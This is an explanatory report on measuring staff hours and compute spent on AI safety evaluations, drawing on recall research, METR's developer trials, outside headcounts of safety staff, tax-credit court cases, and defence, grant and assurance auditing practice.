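"Staff time" can mean four things. Suppose a salaried researcher spends 12 weeks on a team that runs safety evaluations. The researcher adds one to the team's *headcount*. At 40 hours a week, the company pays for 480 hours, the *paid hours*. The researcher spends 130 of those hours on one evaluation, and these are the *hours worked* on it. During three of the 130 hours, the researcher finds a fault that had made the model look harmless. That discovery is the researcher's main *contribution*, and its value has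 little to do with how long it took.

| Claim | Measure it needs |
|---|---|
| "Forty people work on safety testing" | Headcount, with part-time work stated |
| "Testing this release cost $3 million in wages" | Paid hours, divided among activities |
| "Evaluators had enough time to test this release" | Hours worked on that evaluation, by week |
| "Safety research kept pace with capabilities research" | Contribution |

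Personnel files can prove a headcount but not that evaluators had enough time, because all 40 people listed may have spent most of the quarter on other work.

Contribution is the hardest to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists possible proxies for a researcher's performance, including code commits, salary, compute budget and completed goals. It warns that such measures may miss the most important work, because a breakthrough can follow a long unproductive period. An auditor should usually report hours and leave contribution to people who can judge the research.

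### From timesheets to surveys

The best evidence of hours worked is a timesheet that staff fill in every day, with a code for each project. If somebody enters Monday's hours at the end of the quarter, the entry relies on memory just as a survey answer does, so an auditor should compare the date of each entry with the date of the work. Timesheets also miss overtime if the software accepts no more than 40 hours a week, and they can overstate the hours spent on projects that still have money in the budget. Courts and contract auditors have their own rules for cases where timesheets are missing.

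Software could replace timesheets. Chan and colleagues propose a program that would use AI to sort what is on a researcher's screen into activities, such as debugging, running experiments or reviewing AI output. Researchers would not have to remember what they did, but the software would not record time they spent thinking away from the computer. Employees may also object on privacy grounds.

Project assignments are the next best source. They show who was supposed to work on an evaluation and from what date, and the company usually wrote them before anyone asked for figures. But assignments are only plans, so they leave out colleagues who helped informally and overstate the time of people still finishing their previous project.

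Code and document history shows what people worked on and when. It misses reading, discussion and experiments that nobody saved, and it overstates work that produces a lot of text. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that developers allowed to use AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. It is therefore safer to count the days on which someone changed the evaluation's files than to count lines.

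Calendars record discussions that code history misses, but they leave out most solitary work. They also overstate meeting time when people skip recurring meetings. Using meetings to estimate the share of total time spent on a project requires a strong assumption. If an employee works 40 hours a week and 2.4 of their 10 meeting hours concern the evaluation, an estimate of 24% assumes that the other 30 hours divide in the same way.

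Managers' estimates can include work that left no record, such as a week spent reading transcripts. But these estimates tend to follow the plan, so they may overstate time spent on projects the managers consider important and miss time their staff spent helping other teams.

Interviews and surveys can cover almost any kind of work, including abandoned set-ups and advice given in a corridor. They come last because they depend most on memory, and because people who have left the company are hard to reach. Going through dated records with someone in an interview can produce much better answers than having them fill in a percentage on a form.

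### A team of 40 people

Suppose 40 people worked for 12 weeks on several projects, including a safety evaluation. At 40 hours a week, payroll gives a control total of 40 × 12 × 40 = 19,200 paid hours. There are no timesheets, and the other sources disagree about what share of those hours went to the evaluation.

| Source | Share of time | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Code and document history | 18% | 3,456 |
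| Calendars | 24% | 4,608 |
| Managers' estimates | 30% | 5,760 |

The auditor also needs to check the control total. If each person took a week off, the team worked 17,600 hours. If they also worked 50 hours in each remaining week, the total is 22,000. Even if everyone agrees that the evaluation took 24% of the team's time, it could have taken anywhere from 4,224 to 5,280 hours.

It is tempting to average the three shares and report 24%. The usual formula would then give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, or about 15 with a proper allowance for having only three figures. Both margins assume that the sources err independently. In practice, each estimate is

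estimated share = true share + shared bias + the source's own error

Averaging reduces each source's own errors but not the bias they share. Suppose team members spent 10% of their time reading transcripts on their own. This work produced no code and needed no meetings, so it was missing from the code and calendar records, which managers also used for their estimates. If the sources were right about everything else, the true share would be about 34%. Adding more sources that miss the same work would make the auditor more confident without correcting the error.

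It is better to apply each source only to the kind of work it covers. Suppose a typical week had 20 hours of writing code and documents, 8 hours of meetings and 12 hours of other work. Taking 18% of the writing and 24% of the meetings gives about 5.5 hours on the evaluation. All, some or none of the other 12 hours could also have gone to the evaluation, so its share of staff time lies between about 14% and 44%, or roughly 2,650 to 8,410 hours. This range is much wider than the one in the table, but it shows the auditor that the other work needs investigating.

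A sample of detailed interviews can narrow it. The auditor picks 10 of the 40 people at random and goes through the 12 weeks with each of them, using their calendars, messages and code. They account for all the hours in each week, including those spent on other projects. Suppose the interviews put the evaluation's share 9 percentage points higher on average than the same people's calendars did, and that this gap varied between people with a standard deviation of 6 points. Adding 9 points to the whole team's calendar figure of 24% gives 33%, with a 95% margin of

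2.26 × (6 / √10) × √(1 − 10/40) ≈ 3.7 percentage points

The multiplier is 2.26 instead of the usual 1.96 because the sample is small. The last term adjusts for the auditor having interviewed a quarter of the team. The result is about 5,600 to 7,050 hours, almost entirely above the range from the three original sources.

Comparing each person's interview with their own calendar gives a more precise estimate than the interviews alone, because people's shares of time probably vary much more than the gaps between their interview and calendar figures. The interviews also show why the calendar figure was too low. But the margin of error covers only chance in who was selected for interview. If all 10 people misremember in the same direction, the estimate will be off by more than that margin.

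### How well people remember their hours

Researchers test how well people remember their working time by comparing their estimates with time diaries, in which respondents account for everything they did the previous day. Diaries are generally more accurate because the recall period is short and the activities have to add up to 24 hours.

*The overestimated workweek revisited* (Robinson, Martin and colleagues, 2011) found from American and Belgian diaries that workers overestimated their hours by 5 to 10%. Frazis and Stewart tried to reproduce the American results in *Is the workweek really overestimated?* (2014) and found errors in them. In one case, the published averages implied a negative share of men among the respondents.

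In Frazis and Stewart's corrected figures, the error in reported hours depends on the question. People who gave their "usual" weekly hours in the time-use survey overstated them by 3.7 hours, or about 10%. When a separate survey asked people how many hours they had actually worked in the previous week, the average was 0.9 hours below the diary figure for comparable weeks. That survey first asked about time off and overtime, which may have helped people remember. An auditor can do the same by asking about specific weeks, and about absences and late nights before the total.

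The close match is between averages. Each diary covered a single day, two to five months after the other survey, so the comparison doesn't measure how well any individual remembered a particular week. Large individual errors could have cancelled out across thousands of people, but they might not cancel out in a sample of 10.

People who report very long hours show the largest gaps between estimate and diary. Frazis and Stewart also explain that this pattern can arise even if exaggeration has nothing to do with how much people really work, because anyone who exaggerates is more likely to end up in the group reporting long hours. The pattern therefore doesn't establish the common reading that hard workers exaggerate most. An auditor shouldn't automatically reduce a claim of 60 hours a week, but should look for other evidence, such as door-badge or login records. *Measuring Time at Work* (1998)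 used a similar check, comparing reported hours with the times people left for work and returned.

People seem to be worse at estimating single activities than total hours. *Measuring the complexity of hours at work* (2002) cites research in which people overestimated paid work by 10 to 15% but housework by up to 50%, even when asked about specific tasks such as cooking or laundry. People overestimated time spent on volunteer work by far more.

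Time spent evaluating AI models may be as hard to estimate as time spent on laundry, because both have no fixed hours and people mix them with other work. If the 10 interviewees overstated their evaluation work by 50%, the true share would be 22% instead of 33%, which is below the calendar figure. The interviewees should therefore account for every project in the same week. Someone who claims 20 hours for the evaluation, 15 for another project and 15 for meetings must then reduce one of those figures or explain why the week had 50 hours.

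### What METR's trial found about perceived speed

METR's 2025 trial is often cited as evidence that developers can't judge their own work. In the trial, Becker and colleagues paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the tasks took about two hours each. The programmers listed the tasks in advance and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to be done with or without AI allowed, which at the time mostly meant the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

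| | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The 95% interval for the measured slowdown was 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but the developers were clearly wrong, on average, to believe they had worked 20% faster.

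The developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. To estimate the time saved, they had to compare the hours they had spent with the hours they would have spent without AI, which nobody could observe. Suppose a task took five hours with AI. A developer who thought AI had shortened it by 20% would believe it would have taken 6.25 hours without AI, while the trial's average result implies about 4.2. The five-hour figure could be correct in either case.

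The measured times were self-reports that the developers gave after finishing each task, so citing the trial as proof that people can't report their hours undermines its main finding. The developers also had a good idea of which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't, where 1 would be a perfect match in relative length.

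Screen recordings provided a partial check on the reported times. Becker and colleagues labelled 128 recordings in detail, then excluded those with cheating, long recording faults or a gap of more than 20% between recorded and reported time. They kept 74, so at most 54 had gaps that large. The trial is consistent with people reporting their hours fairly accurately soon after a short task, but it didn't test whether they can remember, months later, how they divided their time among several projects over a quarter.

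Its results are more directly relevant to surveys that ask how many hours AI saves. Chan and colleagues suggest asking this to track automation, but acknowledge that the answers are subjective and that novelty may inflate them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, also cites earlier METR research on the difficulty of getting calibrated answers from such surveys. An auditor shouldn't add reported savings to recorded hours to calculate how much work a team did.

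In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer AI tools, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result was clearly different from zero.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and the pay had fallen to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR thinks AI was probably speeding up developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

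The second trial gives more reason than the first to doubt reported hours. Some developers found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an AI agent completed it. If someone supervises three agents for four hours, each on a separate task, and reports four hours per task, the total is 12 hours. Comparing that total with the length of the working day would reveal the overcount, but not how to divide the four hours among the tasks.

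### Counting safety staff from outside

Outsiders can't see payroll or interview a random sample of employees, so they count people. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, March 2026), a Bloomberg column, published an estimate by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. According to the full column in Mint, Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees in total, so about 3.4% worked full time on safety.

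Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It defined safety broadly, to include security and protecting users' mental health as well as alignment. It also included fellows on temporary contracts, participants in bug bounties (programmes that reward people for reporting flaws) and people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff". Some of these people may not have worked full time on safety, or even been employees. But the search probably missed staff whose online profiles don't mention safety.

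OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the estimates were too low, but none provided its own figure. Anthropic said the count of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number whose daily job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, because safety work is part of all its main teams. xAI did not respond.

The objection is plausible, because a headcount of specialists leaves out everyone who works on safety part of the time. If 1,000 other employees at the four companies spent a fifth of their time on safety, they would add the equivalent of 200 full-time staff and raise the total by more than half. But the companies could test this with their own records, and an auditor has no reason to accept claims of "embedded" safety work unless project assignments or interviews support them.

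The share also depends on which employees are in the denominator. Chan and colleagues would exclude sales, legal and product staff from a count of AI researchers. If half of the 11,000 employees did research, the same 373 people would make up 6.8% of them. Anthropic's estimate that 6% of its research compute went to safety is not evidence for this figure, because it covers a different company and a different resource.

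The Glass.ai count is a useful rough estimate of how many people at these companies publicly identify with safety work, but it provides no evidence of how many hours they spent on a particular release. The companies could easily improve on it, since their personnel departments already know how many people work on each team.

### When AI agents do much of the work

Staff hours are a reasonable measure of labour when people do most of the work themselves, but at Anthropic, AI is quickly taking on more of it. The share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August 2026, according to its R&D Automation Index. More than 90% of the work was at a level where AI does at least "large chunks of work under close human direction", according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

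The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than 60 tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. At level 2, AI assists while a human leads the work. At level 3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task while a human makes the decisions and puts the parts together. At level 4, AI leads, completing most of the task from a general request while a human supervises and approves the result. At level 5, AI works autonomously, with little or no human involvement. Anthropic found no level 5 work in the areas it measured.

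IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company produced its ratings:

1. It sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from Slack messages and other internal records from July 2026.
2. It organised them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, of which 378 were at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI was involved.
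4. A separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

Since the tasks came from written records, the index probably underrepresents work that nobody wrote about. The ratings also depend on judgement, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". At least 64% of Anthropic's work was at level 3, just below the level that counts as AI-led. If other raters moved a quarter of that work up a level, the AI-led share would rise from 26% to 42%.

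Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today. Human auditors could test the ratings by classifying a random sample of the tasks themselves. If each task counted equally and the true AI-led share were 26%, a sample of 400 tasks would have a margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points. A sample that size could confirm the large increase since February, but not small monthly changes.

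An auditor can't use the index to adjust staff hours, because it rates how much of each kind of task Claude can complete, not the share of working time Claude replaces. A task that staff hand over might have taken ten minutes a week or occupied a whole team.

The same number of hours can also represent very different amounts of work. Suppose an evaluation took 5,000 staff hours in February and a similar one took 2,000 in August. The team may have done less testing, or it may have done more testing with agents, and staff hours alone aren't enough to tell which. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Staff hours alone would not have revealed that acceleration either.

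Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents is an extreme case of work done mostly by automated systems. In August, one system checked more than a billion agent decisions. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. If each of those 50 took two hours to review, the work would occupy two or three full-time employees. These hours alone would greatly understate the scale of the monitoring, and the number of decisions checked would not show how little of it a human sees.

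Counting agents' hours as if they were human hours would not solve the problem. With about 30,000 agents running at once, Anthropic would accumulate 19,200 agent-hours in 38 minutes, which equals the 40-person team's paid hours over 12 weeks. An agent may spend much of an hour waiting for a program to finish, or complete in minutes what would take a person all day.

Another option is to estimate how long people would have needed for the same work. This requires the same kind of comparison that the developers in METR's first trial got wrong, one that nobody can observe, and it can lack a sensible answer. The Decoder describes an Anthropic test in which a model has to speed up training code. An experienced researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, while Claude Mythos Preview made it roughly 52 times as fast. Nobody knows how long a person would need to match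 that, or whether one could.

The compute figures already include agents' work, because agents run on chips. Converting that work into hours and adding it to staff time would count it twice. It is clearer to report the compute that agents used on an evaluation next to the human hours, and to divide those hours into doing the work directly, instructing agents and checking their results. A fall in total hours is less worrying if people still spend as much time checking results than if they have stopped reading them.

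## How tax and government-contract auditors treat missing time records

Companies and the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) have argued for decades about how much paid staff time went to one project when nobody recorded it. The answer can decide whether a company gets a research tax credit. Court judgments describe the evidence each company offered and why the judges accepted or rejected it, but they can't show how accurate the estimates were because nobody knew the true hours.

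Defence auditors and the federal agencies that fund research also face missing time records, and they mostly try to prevent them by making people record their time as they work.

### The research credit and the business component

In its regular form, the research credit is

credit = 20% × (qualified research expenses − base amount)

The base amount depends on the company's past research spending, so the credit rewards increases in that spending. Qualified expenses include wages for doing research, directly supervising it or directly supporting it. Most companies lack timesheets for salaried staff, so they often estimate the share of time each person spent on research and multiply it by that person's pay.

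The unit of work is the *business component*, which the IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025) define as any product, process, software, technique, formula or invention that the company sells, leases, licenses or uses in its business. For an AI developer, a model release would probably be one component and a new training technique another.

Research on each component has to pass four tests:

- Its costs count as research costs under tax law.
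- It aims to discover technological information.
- The company intends to use that information in a new or improved component.
- At least 80% of the research activities are part of a process of experimentation, which means testing alternatives systematically.

If a component fails the tests, the company can apply them to a smaller part of it. For example, a shipbuilder that doesn't qualify for a whole ship might still qualify for a redesigned part.

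Another 80% rule applies to individual employees. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in 2014 that a company can count all of an employee's wages if at least 80% of them were for qualified work. For an employee paid $200,000, raising the estimate from 79% to 80% increases the wages claimed from $158,000 to $200,000. An auditor who finds many estimates just above 80% should ask how the company arrived at them.

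### The Cohan rule

George M. Cohan, a Broadway performer and producer, spent heavily on travel and entertainment in the early 1920s but kept no records. The tax board allowed him no deduction. In 1930 a federal appeals court ruled that the board should have allowed something, because it had accepted that Cohan spent money. The court told the board to estimate the amount as closely as it could, and let it choose a lower figure for a taxpayer "whose inexactitude is of his own making". According to Taft's *R&D Tax Credits*, the court also thought Cohan probably could not have documented the expenses properly.

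Companies that claim the research credit still rely on the *Cohan rule*, which lets a court estimate expenses when records are incomplete, although Congress abolished the rule for travel and entertainment in 1962. The company must prove that it had some qualifying expenses before the court may estimate the amount. If witnesses credibly put an engineer's time on a qualifying project at 20 to 40%, for example, the court could allow 20%.

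### Four disputes over estimated time

**United States v. McFerrin (2009).** Arthur McFerrin owned several chemical companies. In 2003, after a consultant's study, he amended the 1999 tax returns to claim a research credit of $472,092. The IRS paid it by mistake, with interest, and the government sued to recover the money. The trial court found that there were no records of the hours worked on any project and rejected rough estimates that employees had made years later.

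In *United States v. McFerrin* (Clement, 2009), the Fifth Circuit set that ruling aside. It held that the trial court had used the wrong definition of research and could not deny the whole credit just because records were missing. If some of the research qualified, the trial court should estimate its cost from testimony and other evidence, including what employees knew about the company's work, but it did not have to accept figures reconstructed years later. The Fifth Circuit sent the case back without confirming McFerrin's estimate.

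Part of the dispute concerned a $6.4 million bonus that McFerrin received in 1999, which depended on the company's profits and cash flow. Clement left the trial court to decide whether any of the bonus was pay for research. AI developers also pay staff partly in bonuses and shares, which can greatly change the cost of an evaluation without changing the hours spent on it.

In *Siemer Milling* (2019), a flour miller claimed research tax credits of about $239,000 over two years. Its accountants based their studies on documents and interviews, and a vice president estimated the time spent on research. The documents included recipes, test orders and lab results, but many had no date or known author. Only one witness had worked on the projects.

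In *Siemer Milling Company v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, Buch (2019) found no evidence that Siemer had followed a methodical plan to test and refine hypotheses, although it had run tests, such as heating flour for different lengths of time and measuring the bacteria. None of the projects qualified for the research tax credit, so the court did not need to decide whether the time estimates were accurate.

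Companies can also gain from a low estimate of past research. Siemer couldn't find the records for its base years, so its accountants used the same vice president's estimates of research hours in those years. They cut the percentage used to calculate the base amount from 3% to 0.2%. For a company with average revenue of $50 million and $1 million of current research expenses, that change would reduce the base from $1.5 million to the legal minimum of $500,000 and raise the credit from nothing to $100,000. An AI developer that wants to report fast growth in safety work has a similar reason to underestimate last year's figure.

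*Moore* (2023, upheld in 2024) involved Nevco, a scoreboard maker whose sole owner was Gayla Moore. On their joint tax return, she and Scott Moore claimed 65% of the salary and bonuses of the company's president, Gary Robert, as research expenses, according to RSM's *R&D continues its losing streak in court* (2023). They argued that Robert spent roughly 50 to 65% of his time on new products, according to Grant Thornton's *Tax Court sides with IRS R&D credit claim*. Payroll records showed how long employees worked but not what they did.

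In *Scott Moore v. CIR*, the IRS accepted that Robert had spent a lot of time on research, and it allowed wages from the engineering department. But Robert couldn't say, even approximately, how much of his research was experimentation. Easterbrook (2024) upheld the Tax Court's decision to allow nothing for Robert's pay, because the Moores had to prove the fraction and no evidence supported any particular number.

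**Little Sandy Coal (2023).** The parent company of an Indiana shipyard claimed a $1,141,713 research credit for developing 11 vessels, according to Halpern's *Tanker, Dry Dock Development Not Qualified for Research Credits*. A technician estimated that 87% of production workers' time on one tanker went to items that differed from an earlier model. Witnesses called the percentages for engineers and managers reasonable or fair.

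In *Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner*, Brennan (2023) upheld the refusal of a shipbuilder's research tax credit because the credit's 80% test applies to people's activities, not to how much of the ship is new. A welder can spend a week on a new part without doing experiments. The same objection applies to an AI developer that labels all work on a new safety system as safety research.

The company also claimed $609,276 in wages for engineers, managers and other office staff, but had not divided them among the vessels. The Tax Court tried a generous assumption, treating all of that money as experimentation on the tanker. Even so, the share was only

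609,276 / (609,276 + 2,505,491) ≈ 19.6%

where $2,505,491 was the tanker's production wages. Brennan thought the Tax Court had been wrong to rule out production work as experimentation, since building a test model can be part of an experiment. But the company had no records to show which production work qualified, so correcting the formula did not help it.

The shipbuilder's engineers had redesigned some parts several times, and that work might have qualified. But the company had claimed entire vessels, and its records weren't detailed enough for the court to consider the parts separately. An AI developer should likewise keep records for each evaluation as well as for the whole release, so that one undocumented activity doesn't undermine everything else.

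### Proving the work and proving its share

Brennan held that a court may estimate expenses only after the company proves that qualifying research took place, so Clement's ruling does not mean that a company can always ask a court to fill in missing hours. That proof can require the company to show what fraction of its research activities were experimentation, because at least 80% must be. In another 2023 case, the Tax Court accepted that companies don't necessarily need time records made as the work happened. They must still show that a particular employee did qualifying work before the court will estimate that person's wages, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States*.

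Calculating the share of staff time spent on an activity requires the total hours to be as well documented as the hours spent on that activity. Suppose evaluators at an AI developer can prove that they spent 800 hours testing release A. The company knows that staff spent 8,000 hours on releases A and B together, but not how many went to each. Testing could have taken anywhere from 10% to 100% of A's staff time. More detailed timesheets for the evaluators would not narrow that range, because the missing figure is the total for A.

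Ordinary business records can help confirm or contradict a claim that research took place. In *Gary C. George & Robin George*, a case about seven research trials at a poultry producer, Greaves (2026) asked whether the research or the study prepared to claim the tax credit came first. Feed recipes and production data confirmed some of the trials and contradicted others, according to KPMG's *U.S. Tax Court* (2026). The company claimed to have tested a new drug dosage, but its feed records showed that the dosage never changed.

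A poultry producer claimed a research tax credit for the cost of chicken feed but not for wages, because it had decided that calculating them was not worth the effort. It still needed a figure for its research spending in earlier years, and proposed an estimate based on a ratio from the years of the claim. The court refused to "wing it with an estimate ungrounded in the record", so under the simplified version of the credit the company received a rate of 6% instead of the usual 14%.

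An AI developer's equivalent of feed recipes would be scheduler logs, model-server requests and access records. Staff create them to keep the systems running, usually before anyone knows how much compute or staff time the company will want to report.

### What companies now report on Form 6765

The IRS is starting to ask for more detail before disputes arise. For tax years beginning after 2025, most companies that claim the research credit on Form 6765 must complete a new part of the form called Section G. In *Section G Retires the Year-End R&D Credit Study*, published in November 2026, Hehle (2026) still expected Section G to become mandatory for 2026 returns and warned that the usual spreadsheets and interviews were not designed for it.

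In Section G, a company lists its business components from largest to smallest until they cover at least 80% of its qualified expenses, or until it has listed 50. It combines the rest in one entry. For each listed component, it gives separate figures for:

- wages for doing, supervising and supporting the research
- supplies
- computer rental
- contract research

Small companies can be exempt, for example if they have no more than $1.5 million in qualified expenses and no more than $50 million in average annual revenue. The IRS allows statistical sampling under certain conditions, but it can accept a form without accepting the sample as proof.

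An auditor of an AI developer can't use Section G as an account of staff time and compute by release without checking what it leaves out. A company with at least $10 million in assets may be able to take research expenses from its audited accounts and report them as a single entry. If that entry covers 80% of the total, the company doesn't have to list any other components.

The figure for computer rental can also be much lower than the developer's compute costs. It covers only off-site computers that the developer does not operate or primarily use. A developer may therefore have to leave out a cluster it rents entirely for itself, and it cannot count chips it owns. The credit also excludes research outside the US and routine quality-control tests, which might include some safety evaluations. Tax returns are confidential, so an outside auditor would normally need the developer's permission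 to see the form.

### Daily timesheets and floor checks in defence contracts

Some US defence contracts reimburse a company's costs, while others pay a fixed price. A company with both kinds has an incentive to record fixed-price hours on the reimbursed contracts, where the government pays for each additional hour. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) therefore expects employees to record their own time every day, with a code for each project. Supervisors approve the timesheets, and corrections should leave the original entry visible and explain the change.

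Employees also record unpaid overtime. Suppose an engineer earns $2,000 a week and works 50 hours, 25 of them on a defence contract. The contract's fair share is half the salary, or $1,000. If the company correctly recorded the 25 contract hours but only 40 hours in total, the share would rise to 62.5% and the charge to $1,250, an increase of a quarter.

In a *floor check*, DCAA auditors arrive without notice, find selected employees at work and ask what they are doing and which charge code they are using. They compare the answers with the timesheets. If 5% of employees are using the wrong code, an auditor who checks 40 people chosen at random has an 87% chance of selecting at least one. But a floor check only provides evidence about the time of the visit, and an employee who knows the expected answer may give it even if it is false.

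Daily records can still be false. In 2018, Northrop Grumman Systems agreed to pay $27.45 million to settle allegations that it had overstated employees' hours on two Air Force contracts. Audits can also be poor. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, reviewed 69 DCAA audits and related assignments and found serious deficiencies in 65. Many auditors had done too little testing to support their conclusions. The review covered more than timekeeping, so it doesn't show how often floor checks miss false timesheets.

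### After-the-fact review in research grants

Daily timesheets suit university researchers less well, because a professor may teach, supervise students and do research in the same hour. The federal rules for charging salaries to grants (Code of Federal Regulations, title 2, section 200.430) accept that a precise division is not always possible in universities, and generally allow percentages instead of hours. The percentages must cover all the work the university pays for, not just work on the grant, and can't total more than 100%.

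A budget estimate alone does not justify a charge. A university can use one temporarily, but it has to review the charge afterwards and correct any error. Suppose a professor earns $60,000 over six months, and a grant's budget assumes 25% of the professor's time. The university can charge the grant $15,000 as the work proceeds, but it must reduce the charge to $9,000 if the review finds that the true share was 15%. It can ignore a change in workload that lasts only a month or two if the salary is divided reasonably between the grant and other work over a longer period.

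Before new rules took effect in December 2014, universities typically relied on *effort reports*, forms on which researchers certified how they had divided their time. Universities complained that the forms were expensive and did little to prevent false charges, since researchers often signed them months after the work. The new rules emphasize universities' internal controls more and no longer prescribe a particular form.

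The time spent on these reports is hard to separate from the time spent on other paperwork. In a 2012 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of universities and funding agencies, lead researchers estimated that 42% of their time on federal projects went to administrative and related tasks. This estimate covers everything from grant applications to safety training, and it relies on memory, which can be poor for individual activities.

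Effort reports sometimes failed too. In 2008, Yale agreed to pay $7.6 million to settle allegations about its federal grants, including that some researchers had charged all their summer work to grants while spending significant time on other work. The percentage in a signed effort report can therefore be as unreliable as an interview if nobody checks it against other evidence.

Grant rules for some public assistance programmes also allow sampling. In *random moment sampling*, staff report what they are doing at randomly chosen moments, so they don't have to remember how they spent a whole quarter.

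### What an AI developer could copy

Keeping records as the work happens would take little effort compared with reconstructing them later. Five minutes a day on timesheets would take the 40 people on the hypothetical evaluation team a total of 200 hours over 12 weeks, or about 1% of their paid time. Asking each person once per working day, at a random time, what they are working on would produce 2,400 answers. If a third of the answers concerned the evaluation, the margin of error would be about 1.9 percentage points, roughly half the margin from interviewing 10 people. This assumes that people answer honestly and don't ignore prompts when they are busy.

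An auditor could also do a floor check on chips. The auditor would select running jobs without notice, in proportion to the chips they use, then ask the owners what each job is for and compare their answers with the labels. The owners would still remember the jobs, and the code and data would still exist. It would be useful to include jobs that an AI agent started, to test whether any employee can explain them.

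The burden of proof is harder to transfer. A company claiming a tax credit normally has to prove its case, and it wants a high figure for current research, so disallowing whatever it can't prove gives it a good reason to keep records. In McFerrin's case, the government was trying to recover a refund it had already paid, so it had to prove how much of the refund was wrong. Missing timesheets can therefore help either side, depending on who has to prove the amount.

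An AI developer close to a legal threshold for training compute may want a low figure rather than a high one. If an auditor left out all the compute whose purpose the developer couldn't prove, the developer would benefit from losing its records.

| Figure | What the company wants | Cautious treatment of unproven work |
|---|---|---|
| Research expenses for this year's tax credit | High | Leave it out |
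| Labour charged to a grant or cost-reimbursed contract | High | Leave it out |
| Training compute near a legal threshold | Low | Count it |
| Compute or staff time for safety | High | Leave it out |

For the hypothetical developer with 4 million unlabelled GPU-hours, a cautious auditor would count all of them towards the legal threshold and none towards safety. These counts can't both be the best estimate of what the jobs were for, so the auditor should report them as bounds. Counting every unlabelled hour towards the threshold could subject a developer to duties that its model shouldn't trigger, so the developer needs a chance to show what the jobs were.

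Both of the developer's incentives favour describing unlabelled jobs as safety tests. Doing so can raise its safety share and also lower its reported training compute, because the European Commission's guidelines don't count purely diagnostic tests towards training compute. An auditor should therefore require one classification of each job for both measures, and look particularly closely at jobs that the developer labelled as safety tests only after someone asked for the figures.

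The tax rules don't provide an estimate for hours that nobody can prove. Robert's research time counted as zero for the credit, even though the IRS agreed that he had done a lot of research. That is a reasonable way to decide who pays, but an auditor who reported zero hours for his research would be giving a number that everyone involved knew was wrong.

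## What an auditor can and cannot conclude after the fact

An auditor has options besides accepting an unproven figure or counting it as zero. Financial auditors often face estimates and missing records, and they have rules for when to accept a figure, when to attach a warning to it and when to decline to give an opinion. In many countries these rules come from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which also has a standard for checking information other than company accounts. An auditor could apply that standard to a developer's statement about GPU-hours or staff time.

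### Accuracy, completeness and materiality

A record is *accurate* if what it contains is right, and *complete* if nothing that belongs in it is missing. An auditor checks a scheduler log for accuracy by picking jobs from it and looking for evidence that each one ran as described. To check for completeness, the auditor has to start from something outside the log, such as a checkpoint file, and look in the log for the job that produced it, because checking entries, however many, can't reveal a job that was never logged.

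An error is *material* if it could reasonably change a decision that somebody bases on the figure. Suppose two developers each report 6% less training compute than they used. One reports 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP even after correction, so the error is immaterial for that purpose. The other reports 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP, and the correction puts it just above the threshold.

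Auditors offer two levels of *assurance*. *Reasonable assurance* is high but not absolute, and the auditor gives an opinion that the figures are right in all material respects. *Limited assurance* takes less work, and often consists mainly of questioning staff and comparing figures. The auditor then reports only that they found nothing to suggest a material error. The standards put no percentage on either level, so "independently assured" means little unless the developer also publishes the level and what work the auditor did.

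A company can't switch from reasonable to limited assurance partway through an engagement just because it lacks the records for reasonable assurance. The standards require a good reason for such a change, and they don't count a shortage of evidence as one.

### When an auditor may accept an estimate

The standards require enough relevant and reliable evidence. Evidence is generally more reliable when it is documented rather than spoken, and when it comes from outside the company. An auditor who relies on the company's own data, such as a job log, must first test it for accuracy and completeness.

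A developer's estimate can pass an auditor's tests. The auditor can compare it with later evidence, for example by checking the estimate of March's GPU-hours against the cloud company's invoice in April. The auditor can also examine the developer's method, data and assumptions, or make a separate estimate and check whether the two are close enough.

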